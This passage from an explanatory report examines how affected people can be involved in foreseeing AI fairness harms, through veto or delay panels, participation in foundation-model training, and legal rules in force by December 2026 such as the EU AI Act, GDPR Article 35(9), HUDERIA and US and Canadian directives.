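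Organisations can also publish a reply to each warning. The US transplant network did this when it agreed to make the waiting-time reviews compulsory. Ofqual published its decisions too, but still went ahead with its model. A published reply lets outsiders judge the organisation's reasons, but doesn't ensure that they are good. Nor does it protect against managers who want different answers, unless someone independent records the warnings first.

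The most demanding proposal, from Mushkani and colleagues, is to let affected people stop a project. A veto would have ended Smart Check before the pilot wrongly flagged anyone, but it would have left applicants with biased caseworkers. A panel of current claimants also may not represent people who would gain from a new system, such as those entitled to benefits who have never applied.

Organisations might find it easier to accept a panel with the right to delay a launch until they had run a particular test and published the result. In Amsterdam, the panel could have used this right to demand a comparison of parents with other applicants, but only if a member had thought of it. No study appears to have tested whether panels with such powers foresee more harms than panels without them.

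### The problem of scale

Involving affected people is harder for general-purpose models, which companies train once and other organisations then use for thousands of different tasks. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ways companies have asked outsiders to help shape such models. In the most common one, paid workers pick the better of two answers, and the company uses their choices to train the model. The workers have no say over which data the company uses or the purposes for which it sells the model.

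Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a model and vote on them, then trained the model on the rules that had wide agreement. This is a reasonable way to find widely shared values but a poor way to find fairness harms. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample. They could propose a rule that mattered only to them, but it would need support from many of the other 980.

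Suresh and colleagues argue that affected people can have only limited influence over a model intended for everyone, because companies have little reason to give up control and people's most useful knowledge is about particular situations. A teacher can say much more about an AI tutor in her own classroom than about whether a model should value respect above clarity. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty. One had gathered members of the public to discuss AI models in general, and said the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful impact.

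How much affected people can contribute before deployment probably depends on the type of harm. The students in India who listed stereotypes, and the testers from nine Asian countries, found problems in general-purpose models without knowing how anyone would use them, because a stereotype can be offensive in almost any setting. Allocative harms, such as wrongly denying people benefits, depend on the decision the model is used for, so nobody can assess that risk until someone proposes using the model in a benefits office.

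Suresh and colleagues propose involving people at two further levels, first in a field such as healthcare and then in each specific use. Suppose hospitals want software that writes up conversations between patients and doctors. Patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, agree on the main risks and test a shared model. Patients and staff at each hospital could then decide whether they want the software. The hospital would not have to repeat the general tests, and its patients would be discussing something concrete.

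This is a sensible division of labour, but the examples are hypothetical. Patient groups would need money and technical staff for the shared work. If the original company's model had learned to give less weight to some patients' pain, the groups could reject it or retrain it to some extent, but they could not change what the company did or control the next version.

### What the law requires in December 2026

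Most of the legal rules on this subject encourage organisations to consult affected people, or require it only "where appropriate". The best-known is Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. As adopted, it requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them.

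The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city with a welfare model like Smart Check would probably have to carry out an assessment. The supermarket would not, even though the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

Article 27 doesn't mention consultation, but Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Kallina and colleagues quote a passage of the Act on promoting stakeholders' participation in design as an example of its general requirements, but the passage comes from a chapter on voluntary codes of conduct.

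Even the duty to carry out an assessment has not yet taken effect. It was due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone it. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 27, now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare, hiring and credit. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the same date.

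The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law that has applied since 2018, goes further. Under Article 35(9), an organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The exceptions are wide, because the organisation can decline in order to protect commercial or public interests.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of its four parts is engagement with stakeholders, but the method is non-binding guidance.

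In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 directs federal agencies to seek feedback on high-impact AI, where appropriate, from end users and the public. The memorandum it replaced also listed affected communities. An agency could satisfy the newer wording by asking its own caseworkers and inviting general comments, without looking for anyone the system might harm. California's privacy rules require businesses to include their own relevant staff in risk assessments, but including consumers and advocacy groups is optional.

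Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they use a system. The assessment questionnaire includes a question about whom the department has consulted. This may prompt a department to consult someone, but it does not require the department to consult the people affected.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Consulting affected people |
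|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 and recital 96 | Public bodies and some companies, from December 2027 | Optional |
| EU data protection law, Article 35(9) | Organisations that must assess a risky use of personal data | Compulsory "where appropriate" |
| HUDERIA | Nobody is bound by it | Recommended |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Feedback from users and the public, where appropriate |
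| California's privacy rules | Businesses that must assess privacy risks | Optional |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The assessment asks about it |

Governments are revising AI rules quickly. The North American entries describe the texts as issued, so an organisation that relies on one should check for later amendments.

No study appears to show that any of these rules has helped an organisation foresee a fairness harm. Article 27 can't have had a direct effect yet. European data protection law has been in force for years, and most of the practitioners Kallina and colleagues surveyed lived in Europe, yet few involved affected non-users. That is discouraging, though not every system in the survey would have needed a data protection assessment.

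The same survey allows a rough test of whether regulation in general makes a difference. In regulated industries, 10 of 58 practitioners had involved affected non-users, compared with 3 of 62 elsewhere. This gap could easily be due to chance, because it was one of 15 comparisons and was not statistically significant after correcting for that number. The clearest difference was that 59% of practitioners in regulated industries had involved their company's legal or compliance team, compared with 29% elsewhere.

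Regulation can still give staff an argument for doing more. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often cite current or expected laws to persuade managers to pay for work on responsible AI. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested borrowing from the US approval process for medical devices, which they said requires companies to involve patients. But Sloane and colleagues warn that when cities made participation workshops a condition of planning permission, some workshops were held just for show and the experts ignored what people told them. A law that required companies to consult people but not to respond to them could easily have the same result.
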